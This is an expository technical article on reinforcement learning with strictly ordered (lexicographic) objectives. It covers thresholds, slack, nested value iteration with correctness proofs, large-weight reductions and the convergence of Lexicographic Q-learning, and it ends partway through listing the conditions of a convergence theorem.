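# Reinforcement learning with strictly ordered objectives: exact lexicographic algorithms and their convergence

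## What it means to learn under strictly ordered objectives

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In lexicographic reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards, ranked in strict order of importance. It maximizes the first, uses the second only to choose among courses of action that do equally well on the first, and so on down the list. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters agree. In a typical example from *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a self-driving car changing lanes must put avoiding collisions first, keeping to its lane second, and regulating its speed third.

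### Learning from one reward

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It then moves to a new state $s'$, with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state; it is stationary if these probabilities do not change with time.

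The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one that arrives now. The value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi)$ is the average of that value over the possible starting states. The Q-value is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

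$$q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v_\pi(s')\right]$$

An agent that had the true Q-values of an optimal policy could simply take the action with the highest one in every state. Usually it does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate. Q-learning, the best-known method, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and changes one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)$$

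Here $r$ is the reward just received, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new evidence is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so the estimate rises from 4 to $4 + 0.1 \times (10 - 4) = 4.6$.

### Several rewards in strict order

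A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) has the same states, actions and transitions as an ordinary MDP, but its reward is a vector $(R_1,\dots,R_m)$ with one entry per objective. Each objective $i$ has its own values, Q-values $q_i$ and average $J_i(\pi)$, and may have its own discount factor $\gamma_i$.

Comparing policies now means comparing vectors. In the lexicographic order, one vector ranks above another if it has the larger entry at the first position where the two differ. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, give the example of $[5,3,4]$, which ranks above both $[5,2,5]$ and $[4,8,1]$. The 8 in the last vector doesn't affect its ranking because its first entry, 4, is already smaller than 5.

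Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal policy through a series of shrinking sets. Let $\Pi_0$ contain all policies. Then, for each objective in turn,

$$\Pi_i=\left\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}\;:\;J_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}J_i(\pi')\right\}$$

So $\Pi_1$ contains the policies that are best on objective 1, $\Pi_2$ contains the policies in $\Pi_1$ that are best on objective 2, and so on. Any policy in $\Pi_m$ is lexicographically optimal. Because the maximum for objective 2 is taken only over $\Pi_1$, a policy outside $\Pi_1$ is excluded even if it scores far higher on objective 2.

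Xue and colleagues use a slightly stronger definition, under which no other policy may rank higher from any state. It rules out policies that satisfy the definition by averages but act badly in states they never reach. An agent can meet this stronger requirement, because *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), an axiomatic treatment of lexicographic preferences in MDPs, proves that some single stationary policy is optimal from every state.

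### A decision with three actions

The smallest useful example has one state, one decision and three actions, after which the episode ends.

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 10 | 5 |
| c | 9.9 | 50 |

Actions a and b tie on objective 1, so $\Pi_1$ contains every policy that never takes c. Of these, the policy that always takes b does best on objective 2, so the answer is b, even though c scores 45 higher on objective 2 and just 0.1 lower on objective 1.

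Many people would choose c here, which points to a real objection to strict ordering. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) calls a lexicographic order potentially "too rigid" because it forbids taking a minimal risk even for a large saving in cost. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein) adds that exact ties are highly unlikely in practice, so a strict order would often yield one policy that is best on the first objective and ignores all the others.

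How much this matters depends on the task. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, recommend ordered criteria for problems that have several optimal solutions, and such problems are easy to find. In their test, an agent played tic-tac-toe with winning or drawing as the first objective and a short game as the second. A win is worth the same whether it takes three moves or five, so ties on the first objective are common. Against the four opponents that did not play perfectly, the agent with both objectives won in about 3.3 steps, and an agent with only the first objective won in about 4.2. Rewards that record only whether an event happened, such as a collision, a win or an arrival, produce ties of this kind, while rewards that measure fuel or time rarely do.

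### Thresholds, slack and constraints

Three neighbouring problems relax the strict order or replace it, and papers often discuss them under the same name.

A threshold is a fixed level above which further gains on an objective do not count. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024), the user sets a threshold $t_i$ for every objective except the last. The value $v_i$ of each of these objectives is replaced by $\min(v_i,t_i)$ before the ordinary lexicographic comparison. With a threshold of 9.5 on objective 1, all three actions in the example score 9.5 on it, so objective 2 decides and c wins. Capping the first objective is a deliberate way to create ties. In the leading example of Gábor and colleagues, a hungry donkey stands between two plates of food and must guard both from theft. Food counts only up to the amount the donkey needs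 to stay alive, so all policies that keep it alive tie on food and are compared on the number of plates stolen.

Slack is a permitted loss measured from the best attainable value. For a journey, Tercan and Prabhu describe "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" as slack and "in 30 minutes" as a threshold. With a slack of 0.2 on objective 1, action c is close enough to 10 to remain eligible, and it is then chosen for its value on objective 2. Wray and colleagues write $\delta_i$ for the total loss that objective $i$ may suffer. They allow each action a loss of only $\eta_i=(1-\gamma)\delta_i$, because a loss of $\eta_i$ at every step adds up to $\eta_i(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\eta_i/(1-\gamma)$. In their driving experiment, an attentive driver accepts ten seconds of extra expected travel time, and the planner uses that time to take roads where the car can drive itself.

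In a constrained problem, the agent maximises one reward while keeping another at or above a fixed level. Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses this formulation. If the agent maximises objective 2 while keeping objective 1 at 9.5 or above, it again takes c.

On the original values, all three rules give a different result from strict ordering, and once those values change, the rules also differ from one another. The table is for an agent that must commit to one action. In the middle column, every value on objective 1 is lower by 1. In the last column, a fourth action d is available, worth 12 on objective 1 and 1 on objective 2.

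| Rule | Original values | Objective 1 lower by 1 | With action d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | b | b | d |
| Threshold of 9.5 on objective 1 | c | b | c |
| Slack of 0.2 on objective 1 | c | c | d |
| Objective 1 must reach 9.5 | c | no action qualifies | c |

The level set by slack changes with the best attainable value, while the threshold and the constraint limit stay fixed. If no policy reaches 9.5, the threshold has no effect and the comparison becomes strict, whereas the constrained problem has no solution. Skalse and colleagues call lexicographic optimisation "qualitatively different" from constrained maximisation partly because the designer does not need to know beforehand what level of safety the environment allows. The difference grows with several constraints. Qiu and colleagues point out that the usual constrained methods treat constraints as an unordered set, so they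 do not specify which to drop when two conflict. Tercan and Prabhu describe restoring the order by imposing the most important constraint alone, adding the others one by one, and stopping when the problem becomes infeasible. With $K$ objectives, this can mean solving about $K$ constrained problems.

Constraints can also make randomising worthwhile. If objective 1 must average at least 9.95, the best policy chooses b and c with equal probability, which gives exactly 9.95 on objective 1 and 27.5 on objective 2. Under strict ordering, mixing in c never helps, because any chance of taking c lowers objective 1.

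Adding the rewards together with a weight $w$ on objective 1 can give the same choice as the strict order if $w$ is large enough, but a designer who does not know the values cannot tell how large it must be. In the example, b beats c when $10w+5>9.9w+50$, which requires $w$ to exceed 450. If c were worth 9.99 on objective 1, $w$ would have to exceed 4,500. A large weight also magnifies errors. At $w=450$, an error of 0.01 in the estimate for objective 1 shifts the total by 4.5, nearly the whole difference between a and b on objective 2.

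### A short history

Ordered objectives were studied in sequential decision theory before reinforcement learning existed as a field. Wray and colleagues trace them to work by Mitten in 1974, for a fixed number of steps, and by Sobel in 1975, for an unlimited number. Gábor and colleagues brought them into learning in 1998 with a form of Q-learning that breaks only exact ties, and argued that its convergence would follow from analyzing one objective at a time. In 2015 Wray and colleagues added slack and let the order of objectives depend on the state, and Wray and Zilberstein extended the model to agents that observe their state only in part. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues proved convergence for a family of algorithms, some of which learn Q-values while others adjust the policy directly. The family includes the 1998 algorithm as its zero-tolerance case, but their main theorem excludes that case.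 Convergence in the limit does not bound how much an agent loses while learning. In 2025 Xue and colleagues published what they describe as the first algorithm for multi-objective reinforcement learning with provable regret guarantees, where regret is the total shortfall on an objective over all learning episodes. Researchers have studied ordered objectives since at least 2018 in the simpler setting of bandits, which are decision problems without changing states. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the rewards of all objectives together to do better than the known limit for a learner with a single objective, and *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) gives a regret bound per objective for bandits whose rewards depend on a matrix of low rank. For direct policy adjustment, Tercan and Prabhu in 2024 and Qiu and colleagues in 2025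 introduced projection methods, which alter each learning step so that progress on a lower objective does not undo progress on a higher one.

### Why small errors change the answer

In the three-action example, raising the first value of a from 10 to 10.001 breaks the tie and makes a the only optimal action, so the result on objective 2 drops from 5 to 0. Lowering the first value of b to 9.999 has the same effect. Either change would have this effect even if it were only a billionth.

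Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such jump. If every Q-value changes by at most 0.001, their maximum also changes by at most 0.001, and an agent that picks the wrong one of two nearly equal actions loses almost nothing. Convergence proofs rely heavily on the fact that taking the maximum does not magnify differences. Gábor and colleagues noted that under the lexicographic order, no way of measuring distance between value vectors preserves this property.

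When an agent learns from samples, noise can make it choose the wrong action between two that tie on objective 1. Suppose each observed reward on objective 1 carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent averages 800 observations per action. The difference between two averages then has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is small enough to tell c from b about 98 times in 100. More observations would not settle the comparison between a and b, because their true values are equal but noise almost always makes their averages differ. If the noise is alike for both actions, a comes out ahead half the time. An agent that chooses the action with the higher average therefore ends up with a in half of all runs and earns 2.5 on objective 2 on average, where b would have earned 5. The mistake cannot be detected from the agent's results on objective 1, because a and b are equally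 good on that objective.

Removing the noise by fixing the rewards does not solve this problem. If all estimates start at zero and the learning rate is a constant below 1, both estimates rise towards 10, and the action that the agent has tried more often has the higher estimate. If that action is a, the agent prefers it, tries it again and widens the gap.

The usual remedy is a tolerance $\tau$, a margin within which the algorithm treats two estimates as tied. It has the same form as slack, but its purpose is to absorb estimation error, not to permit a sacrifice. The tolerance must be wide enough to cover the difference between the estimates for a and b. If it is 0.1 or more, however, the algorithm also treats c as tied, even when every estimate is exact, and this limit is not available to the agent in advance.

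## Solving the problem when the environment is known

When the agent knows every transition probability and reward, it has no estimation noise and can recognise exact ties. Running an ordinary single-reward planning method once per objective then finds a lexicographically optimal policy.

### One objective at a time

The method narrows the set of actions allowed in each state $s$, starting from the set $A_0(s)$ of all available actions. The planner performs two steps for each objective $i=1,\dots,m$ in turn.

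1. It solves the planning problem for objective $i$ alone, allowing only the actions in $A_{i-1}(s)$. This means finding the values that satisfy

$$v_i(s)=\max_{a\in A_{i-1}(s)}q_i(s,a),\qquad q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma_i v_i(s')\right]$$

2. It keeps in each state only the actions that attain the maximum:

$$A_i(s)=\{a\in A_{i-1}(s)\;:\;q_i(s,a)=v_i(s)\}$$

The actions in $A_i(s)$ are the surviving actions. After the last objective, every policy that takes only actions from $A_m(s)$ is lexicographically optimal.

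The equation in step 1 is the Bellman optimality equation, with the maximum restricted to surviving actions. Value iteration solves it by starting from any guess for $v_i$ and repeatedly replacing the guess with the right-hand side computed from it. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma_i$, but the error may not reach zero, so two tied actions can still have different computed values when the planner stops. Policy iteration avoids this by solving a set of linear equations for the exact values of one policy, improving the policy, and repeating. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so policy iteration ends with exact values.

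A small example has two states, X and Y, and a discount factor of 0.5 for both objectives. In X the agent can wait, which keeps it there, or move to Y. In Y it can work or rest, and it stays in Y either way.

| State and action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | $q_1$ | $q_2$ over surviving actions | $q_2$ over all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, wait | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| X, move | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
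| Y, work | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Y, rest | 1 | 10 | 3 | removed | 20 |

On objective 1, working forever in Y is worth $2+1+0.5+\dots=4$. Resting once and then working is worth $1+0.5\times4=3$, so the planner removes resting. In X, waiting forever is worth 2 and moving is worth $0+0.5\times4=2$, so the planner keeps both. On objective 2, Y is now worth only 2, because the agent has to work there. Moving is therefore worth 1 and waiting is worth 2, so the planner chooses to wait in X and work in Y.

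The last column shows what happens if the planner solves objective 2 over all actions and applies the filter only when it chooses an action. Moving then appears to be worth 10, because its value is computed as if the agent will rest in Y. The agent moves but is not allowed to rest there, so it gets 1 on objective 2 instead of the 2 it would have got by waiting.

### Why the procedure is correct

The proof rests on a formula for how much a policy loses. Take one objective, drop its index, and define the loss of an action as $\ell(s,a)=v(s)-q(s,a)$. This is never negative for an allowed action, and it is zero exactly when the action survives. A policy $\pi$ that takes $a$ in $s$ falls short of the optimum by $\ell(s,a)$ plus the discounted shortfall from the next state. Applying this step by step gives

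$$v(s)-v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The part left over after $n$ steps is at most $\gamma^n$ times a fixed number, so it tends to zero as $n$ grows. Since no term in the sum is negative, the total is zero only if every term is zero. A policy therefore attains the optimum from $s$ exactly when it has zero probability of ever taking a non-surviving action. The argument also applies to randomised and history-dependent policies.

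The remaining objectives follow by induction. After objective 1, the policies that use only surviving actions are exactly those that are optimal on objective 1 from every state. The surviving actions and their original transitions form a smaller finite MDP, so the same argument applies to objective 2, then to objective 3, and so on. The objectives may have different discount factors, because each stage uses only its own.

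The definition by averages allows a policy to behave badly in states it never reaches. Replacing its actions there with surviving ones changes none of its averages $J_i$. Removing those actions therefore does not change the best attainable average on each objective, and the procedure's answer satisfies both definitions.

### What goes wrong with long-run averages

If every policy reaches a terminal state, the proof also works with $\gamma=1$, because the expected sum of losses stays finite and every loss counts in full. A task that never ends needs another criterion. Skalse and colleagues interpret $\gamma=1$ as the limit-average, the long-run reward per step, though their convergence theorem for value-based learning requires discounting or termination. Under a limit-average, a policy's shortfall is the long-run average of its losses. A single loss does not change that average, so a policy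 can take a non-surviving action and still be optimal.

The procedure can fail with only two states, X and Y. In each state, the agent can stay, with reward 0 on objective 1, or cross to the other state, with reward −1. On objective 2, staying in X earns 0, staying in Y earns 1, and crossing earns 2. An agent that starts in X should cross once and then stay in Y. Its long-run average rewards are then 0 on objective 1 and 1 on objective 2, because a single crossing does not affect the long-run average.

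A planner can filter actions here in two natural ways, and both can fail. The Bellman equation for averages gives each state a relative value $h(s)$, which records one-off gains and losses:

$$g+h(s)=\max_a\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s')+h(s')\right]$$

For objective 1, the best average $g$ is 0, and equal relative values for X and Y solve the equation. With these values, crossing scores 1 lower than staying, so the planner removes it and the agent remains in X, averaging 0 on both objectives. Setting $h(Y)=h(X)+1$ also solves the equation but keeps the right action, so the result depends on which solution the planner finds. If the planner instead keeps every action after which the best average is still attainable, all four actions survive. Crossing at every step is then best for objective 2, and the averages are −1 for objective 1 and 2 for objective 2.

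The procedure still works in problems where every stationary policy settles into a single group of states, wherever it starts. Only losses inside that group affect the average, so an optimal policy uses actions the procedure keeps there. Its choices elsewhere don't affect any objective's average, so the planner can replace them freely.

### Does the Bellman equation hold?

Xue and colleagues list "Failure of Bellman Optimality" as a main obstacle, and Tercan and Prabhu write that the Bellman equation does not hold in lexicographic MDPs. Both statements are consistent with the proof above, but for different reasons.

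The counterexample from Xue and colleagues has two actions in one state, with Q-values of $[2,3]$ and $[1,4]$ under the lexicographically optimal policy. That policy takes the first action, so the state is worth 3 on objective 2, although the largest Q-value on that objective is 4. This correctly shows that the value of a state can differ from the maximum over *all* actions. The restricted equation still holds, because it takes the maximum only over actions that survive objective 1, and here only the first action does. A learner does face the difficulty they describe, because it has only estimates and cannot be sure which actions survive.

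The restricted equation has appeared in earlier work. In 1998, Gábor and colleagues gave conditions under which a Bellman optimality equation holds and stationary policies are optimal for a fixed total order over value vectors. They treat the special case where each criterion can be evaluated independently. They warn that the analysis needs care because numerical convergence differs from convergence in the order. For example, the vectors $[-1,1],[-\tfrac12,1],[-\tfrac13,1],\dots$ all rank below $[0,0]$, but their limit $[0,1]$ ranks above it. The nested procedure avoids this problem by finishing objective 1 before starting objective 2. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) write out the equation with the restricted maximum and use it to train a driving agent.

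Tercan and Prabhu's objection is correct for thresholds, which are their concern. They note that Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping to a strict order.

### Why thresholds break it

A threshold applies to the whole return, while a Bellman equation works one step at a time. Gábor and colleagues handled thresholds by capping the Q-value at every step. With a threshold $t_i$, their update sets the capped value to the smaller of $t_i$ and the immediate reward plus the discounted capped value of the next state. Li and Czarnecki show that this treats an inequality as an equality, because capping early can lose value that the agent needs later. Suppose the threshold is 5, there is no discounting, and an action gives a reward of −10 and leads to a state worth 20. The action is worth 10, which meets the threshold, but the capped update credits the next state with only 5 and values the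 action at −5.

Tercan and Prabhu use a small maze to show the effect on behaviour. The goal lies two steps above the start, with a penalty tile between them. A four-step detour to the right avoids the tile. Objective 1 rewards reaching the goal, and objective 2 penalises entering penalty tiles. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route has a value of 9 on objective 1 and the detour has a value of $0.9^3\times10=7.29$. Both routes meet a threshold of 7, so the agent should take the detour to avoid the penalty.

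The capped update never finds this policy. An action that enters the goal gets the capped value 7. One step earlier the best value is $0.9\times7=6.3$, and it falls further with distance from the goal. Away from the goal every action is below the threshold, so the agent chooses by objective 1 alone and walks over the penalty tile. Tercan and Prabhu point out that without discounting, every action has the threshold value and nothing makes the agent go to the goal.

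Using the true, uncapped Q-values doesn't solve the problem either. Next to the goal at the end of the detour, stepping into the goal is worth 10. Walking into the wall leaves the agent in place but is worth 9, because the Q-value is calculated as if the agent will step into the goal next time. Both values exceed 7, and neither action is penalised on objective 2. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of the wall, it walks into the wall forever and earns 0. Li and Czarnecki note that the policies allowed by thresholded Q-learning can be arbitrarily bad, even when a policy that meets the threshold exists.

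How much the agent can give up depends on what it has already received, which the state does not record. One remedy is to add this information to the state. Tercan and Prabhu describe a driver with a fixed budget for tolls who wants the most enjoyable trip within it. In the new problem, a state is a city together with the money left. The reward on arrival is the pleasure of the destination if the driver is within budget, and a penalty otherwise. This is an ordinary MDP with one reward, so standard convergence proofs apply, but it has many more states. Tercan and Prabhu prove that the new problem ranks individual journeys as the thresholded order does. When tolls are random, a threshold on the *expected* toll is a different requirement from a budget for each trip. A route that costs either nothing or 200 with equal probability meets an expected limit of 100, but it breaks a budget of 100 half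 the time.

### Slack and lexicographic value iteration

Wray and colleagues' lexicographic value iteration is the nested procedure with slack. In each state, it keeps an action at objective $i$ if the action's Q-value is within $\eta_i$ of the best. They set $\eta_i=(1-\gamma)\delta_i$, so by the loss formula above, the total loss stays within the permitted $\delta_i$. Li and Czarnecki give a bound of the same form for their own slack.

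The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a permitted total loss of 1, each action may lose at most 0.1. This rules out a single action that loses 0.5 and causes no later loss, even though it uses only half the permitted total. Raising $\eta$ to 0.5 would allow that action, but the agent could then lose 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 5. Tercan and Prabhu judge that slacks small enough for the guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. They also cite later work by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, which found that planning without the bound loses the guarantee but can still be useful in practice.

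No single slack works in the maze. The slack must be at least $9-7.29=1.71$ to allow the detour at the start, but less than $10-9=1$ to rule out walking into the wall beside the goal. Tercan and Prabhu find that, in general, a suitable slack exists only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, well below the usual values near 1. With a slack of 1.71, the total loss is only guaranteed to be at most 17.1, which is more than the whole reward for reaching the goal.

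When slack is positive, $v_1$ may be higher than the value the agent receives on objective 1, because $v_1$ is the best attainable value and the agent may choose a worse action for the sake of objective 2. The restricted equation for objective 2 still gives the exact best value among policies that use only the permitted actions, but this is not necessarily the best value among all policies whose total loss is small enough.

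### Ordered costs on the way to a goal

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) applies the nested procedure to an agent that must reach a goal even though its moves sometimes go wrong. Some costs, such as travel time, add up along the route, while others depend only on the worst step, such as the narrowest gap a robot has to pass through.

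The Bellman equation fails for a worst-step cost, even with only one objective. Suppose the next step costs 5, and the worst step after that will cost 0 or 10 with equal probability. The worst step overall then costs 5 or 10, which averages 7.5. A recursion that uses only the expected future cost, 5, gives $\max(5,5)=5$. Zhang and colleagues make the equation hold again by adding the largest cost so far to the state, much as the state in the toll problem includes the money left.

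They also found that an agent minimising the penalty of its worst step may never reach its destination. Once it has taken a step with a penalty of 30, it can circle forever among cells with penalties of 30 or less without worsening its score. They therefore limit the number of steps and add a large penalty for failing to arrive in time. For missions with several parts, such as visiting one room before another and never entering a third, they add a record of progress to the state. The nested procedure then runs on these enlarged states with a small slack $\varepsilon$ at each stage. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the exact method on a finite problem.

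In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent crossed a grid through one of two gateway cells. For the worst-step objective, the gateways cost 90 and 30, and every other cell cost 20. The agent took the lower-cost gateway both when it minimized only the worst-step cost and when it also minimized a total cost as the second objective. They show one route for each test, so the result illustrates the method but does not measure its performance.

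For the single-objective test, they set the failure penalty to 1,000,000, which does not give arrival strict priority. The worst-step cost can vary by at most 70, so the planner would choose a plan with up to about 7 in 100,000 more chance of failure if it lowered that cost by the full 70.

### One large weight instead

The same idea can replace the whole nested procedure. The planner multiplies objective 1 by a weight $w$, adds objective 2, and solves one ordinary problem. In the three-action example from the introduction, $w$ had to exceed 450. In any finite problem where both objectives have the same discount factor, some finite weight is enough.

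To find a sufficient weight, let $g_1$ be the smallest non-zero loss of any action on objective 1, and let $D_2$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns on objective 2. Take a lexicographically optimal policy and change one action. If the new action survives objective 1, nothing changes there, and objective 2 cannot improve. If it does not survive, the weighted total loses at least $w g_1$ and gains at most $D_2$. No change of this kind can help if

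$$w>\frac{D_2}{g_1}$$

A policy that no single change of action can improve is optimal in an ordinary MDP, so it is also optimal for the weighted reward. Because the inequality is strict, only the lexicographic policies are optimal for the weighted problem. In the three-action example, $D_2=50$ and $g_1=0.1$, so the bound is 500, slightly above the exact figure of 450. If the rewards on objective 2 lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, $D_2$ is at most $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. If the objectives have different discount factors, the weighted sum of returns is not the return of a single discounted reward, so this argument doesn't apply.

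Skalse and colleagues write that there is in general no straightforward way to encode ordered objectives in one reward without sometimes favouring a less important one. The bound is consistent with this, because $g_1$ is hard to estimate even if $D_2$ is easy to estimate. Finding $g_1$, the smallest non-zero loss, requires the exact Q-values of objective 1, and computing those is already the first stage of the nested procedure. The gap $g_1$ can also be tiny. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps ahead is worth about 0.000027 now. If two actions differ only in whether they lead to that reward, and $D_2$ is 10, the bound on the weight is about 380,000.

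The weights multiply as objectives are added. If the three-action example had a third objective, and each level had the same range of 50 and gap of 0.1, the bound would give weights of about 250,000, 500 and 1 for objectives 1, 2 and 3. An action worth 10 on objective 1 would then have a weighted value of about 2.5 million. Near that value, the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning are spaced 0.25 apart, so smaller differences on objective 3 disappear in rounding.

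The large weight is worse for a learner because it multiplies the noise. In the noisy version of the three-action example, 800 observations per action were enough to tell c from b reliably on objective 1. At a weight of 450, the same noise has a standard deviation of 450 instead of 1. The learner then needs about 65,000 observations of each action to make the difference of 5 between a and b equal to two standard errors, even if objective 2 has no noise. A learner that handled the objectives separately would see that difference immediately. The weighted problem is ill-conditioned because an error that is negligible for objective 1 is large enough to determine the choice that objective 2 should make.

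Reduction to a single reward is more natural when each objective is a yes-or-no property. Tercan and Prabhu cite Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), who used formal methods to turn ordered omega-regular objectives into a single-objective problem that standard learning algorithms can solve. An omega-regular objective is a property of an endless run that a finite automaton can check, such as returning to a charging station again and again. The value of a policy on such an objective is the probability that the property holds. Values therefore differ by at most 1, and a weight greater than 1/d on the higher-priority objective preserves the order of two objectives, where d is the smallest non-zero difference in its probability between deterministic policies. However, d is still unknown in advance. Rewards collected during a run can also only approximate the probability, because a finite part of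 a run is not enough to establish that the agent will keep returning.

All these bounds depend on a smallest non-zero gap, which every finite problem has. With a continuous range of policies, the gaps can be arbitrarily small, and perhaps no finite weight is large enough.

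## Lexicographic Q-learning and its convergence proof

A planner that knows the environment can finish objective 1 before it starts on objective 2, but a learner can't, because it has to keep acting and each step brings a reward for every objective. The value-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues learns all the objectives at the same time and filters the actions at every step using its current estimates. Many of these filters are wrong early on, but Theorem 1 in their paper states that the errors disappear and the agent ends with a lexicographically optimal policy. The proof works for Q-learning, apart from a slip in the wording of one condition, but fails for SARSA, a related update rule that the theorem also covers.

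### The algorithm

The agent keeps one table of estimates $Q_i(s,a)$ per objective, and a tolerance $\tau>0$. From the tables it computes estimated versions of the surviving sets. It starts with all actions, $\hat A_0(s)=A_0(s)$, and for each objective in turn keeps

$$\hat A_i(s)=\left\{a\in\hat A_{i-1}(s)\;:\;Q_i(s,a)\ge\max_{a'\in\hat A_{i-1}(s)}Q_i(s,a')-\tau\right\}$$

Each time step then has three parts.

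1. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent explores, choosing any action at random. Otherwise it chooses at random from $\hat A_m(s)$, the actions left after all $m$ objectives.
2. It receives the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_m$ and moves to the next state $s'$.
3. It updates every table:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\left(r_i+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in\hat A_{i-1}(s')}Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

Skalse and colleagues call the first part lexicographic ε-greedy and the third Lexicographic Q-Learning. The update differs from ordinary Q-learning only in its maximum, which is taken over the actions that remain in the next state $s'$ after filtering by the higher-priority objectives. The formula in the paper's main text uses the remaining actions for the current state $s$, but the supplement uses those for $s'$, as the proof requires.

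For a worked step, let $s'$ offer the three actions from the introduction, with noisy estimates and a tolerance of 0.05.

| Action in $s'$ | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9.99 | 0.3 |
| b | 10.03 | 4.8 |
| c | 9.91 | 49 |

The best estimate on objective 1 is 10.03, so the cut-off is 9.98, which eliminates action c and leaves a and b. On objective 2, the best remaining estimate is 4.8, so the cut-off is 4.75 and only b is left. The agent will take b unless it explores.

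Suppose the agent reached $s'$ by an action whose old estimates were 9.5 and 6, and received rewards of 1 and 2. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the target for objective 1 is $1+0.9\times10.03=10.027$, and the estimate rises from 9.5 to 9.553. For objective 2 the maximum covers only a and b, so the target is $2+0.9\times4.8=6.32$ and the estimate rises from 6 to 6.032. A maximum over all three actions would have used action c's value of 49 and raised the estimate to 10.01, the same mistake as in the planning example with states X and Y. Gábor and colleagues warned in 1998 that this component-by-component version of Q-learning is erroneous.

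### Other update rules

SARSA replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next. Its name lists what one update needs: state, action, reward, state, action. Expected SARSA uses the average estimate over the next action, weighted by the agent's current probabilities. Neither rule mentions the surviving sets, which enter only through the agent's choice of action. In the worked step, the rules give these results for objective 2:

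| Rule | Value used for $s'$ | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic Q-learning | 4.8 | 6.032 |
| SARSA, agent takes b next | 4.8 | 6.032 |
| SARSA, agent explores and takes c next | 49 | 10.01 |
| Expected SARSA with $\varepsilon=0.3$ | 8.77 | 6.389 |

Q-learning is an off-policy method that estimates the value of acting optimally from now on, whatever the agent actually does. SARSA is on-policy, so it estimates the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its exploration. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the difference with a three-state problem in which one state contains a low-reward action. An agent that never explores should choose the action that leads towards that state, because that action is worth 75.8 and the alternative is worth 74.9. If the agent explores half the time,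 it will sometimes take the low-reward action by accident, and the alternative becomes better, by 58.8 to 58.6. Because SARSA's estimates include the effect of such accidents, it is attractive where mistakes during learning are harmful.

Double Q-learning addresses a bias in the maximum. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger of the two estimates is then +1 three times out of four, and averages 0.5. In a lexicographic learner this bias can break ties: an action that leads to a state with many near-equal options looks better than an equally good action that leads to a state with one option, and the difference may exceed the tolerance. Double Q-learning keeps two tables per objective, $Q_i^A$ and $Q_i^B$, and at each step updates one of them at random. When it updates the first, it selects the next action with that table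 and evaluates it with the other:

$$Q_i^A(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i^A(s,a)+\alpha\left(r_i+\gamma_i\,Q_i^B(s',a^*)\right),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'\in\hat A_{i-1}(s')}Q_i^A(s',a')$$

If the errors in the two tables are independent, the evaluation in the example averages 0, which is the correct value. The agent chooses its actions using the average of the two tables.

### What Theorem 1 requires

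According to Theorem 1, the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy with Lexicographic Q-learning, SARSA or Expected SARSA, provided that five conditions hold.

1. The environment has finitely many states and actions.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy reaches a terminal state with probability one.
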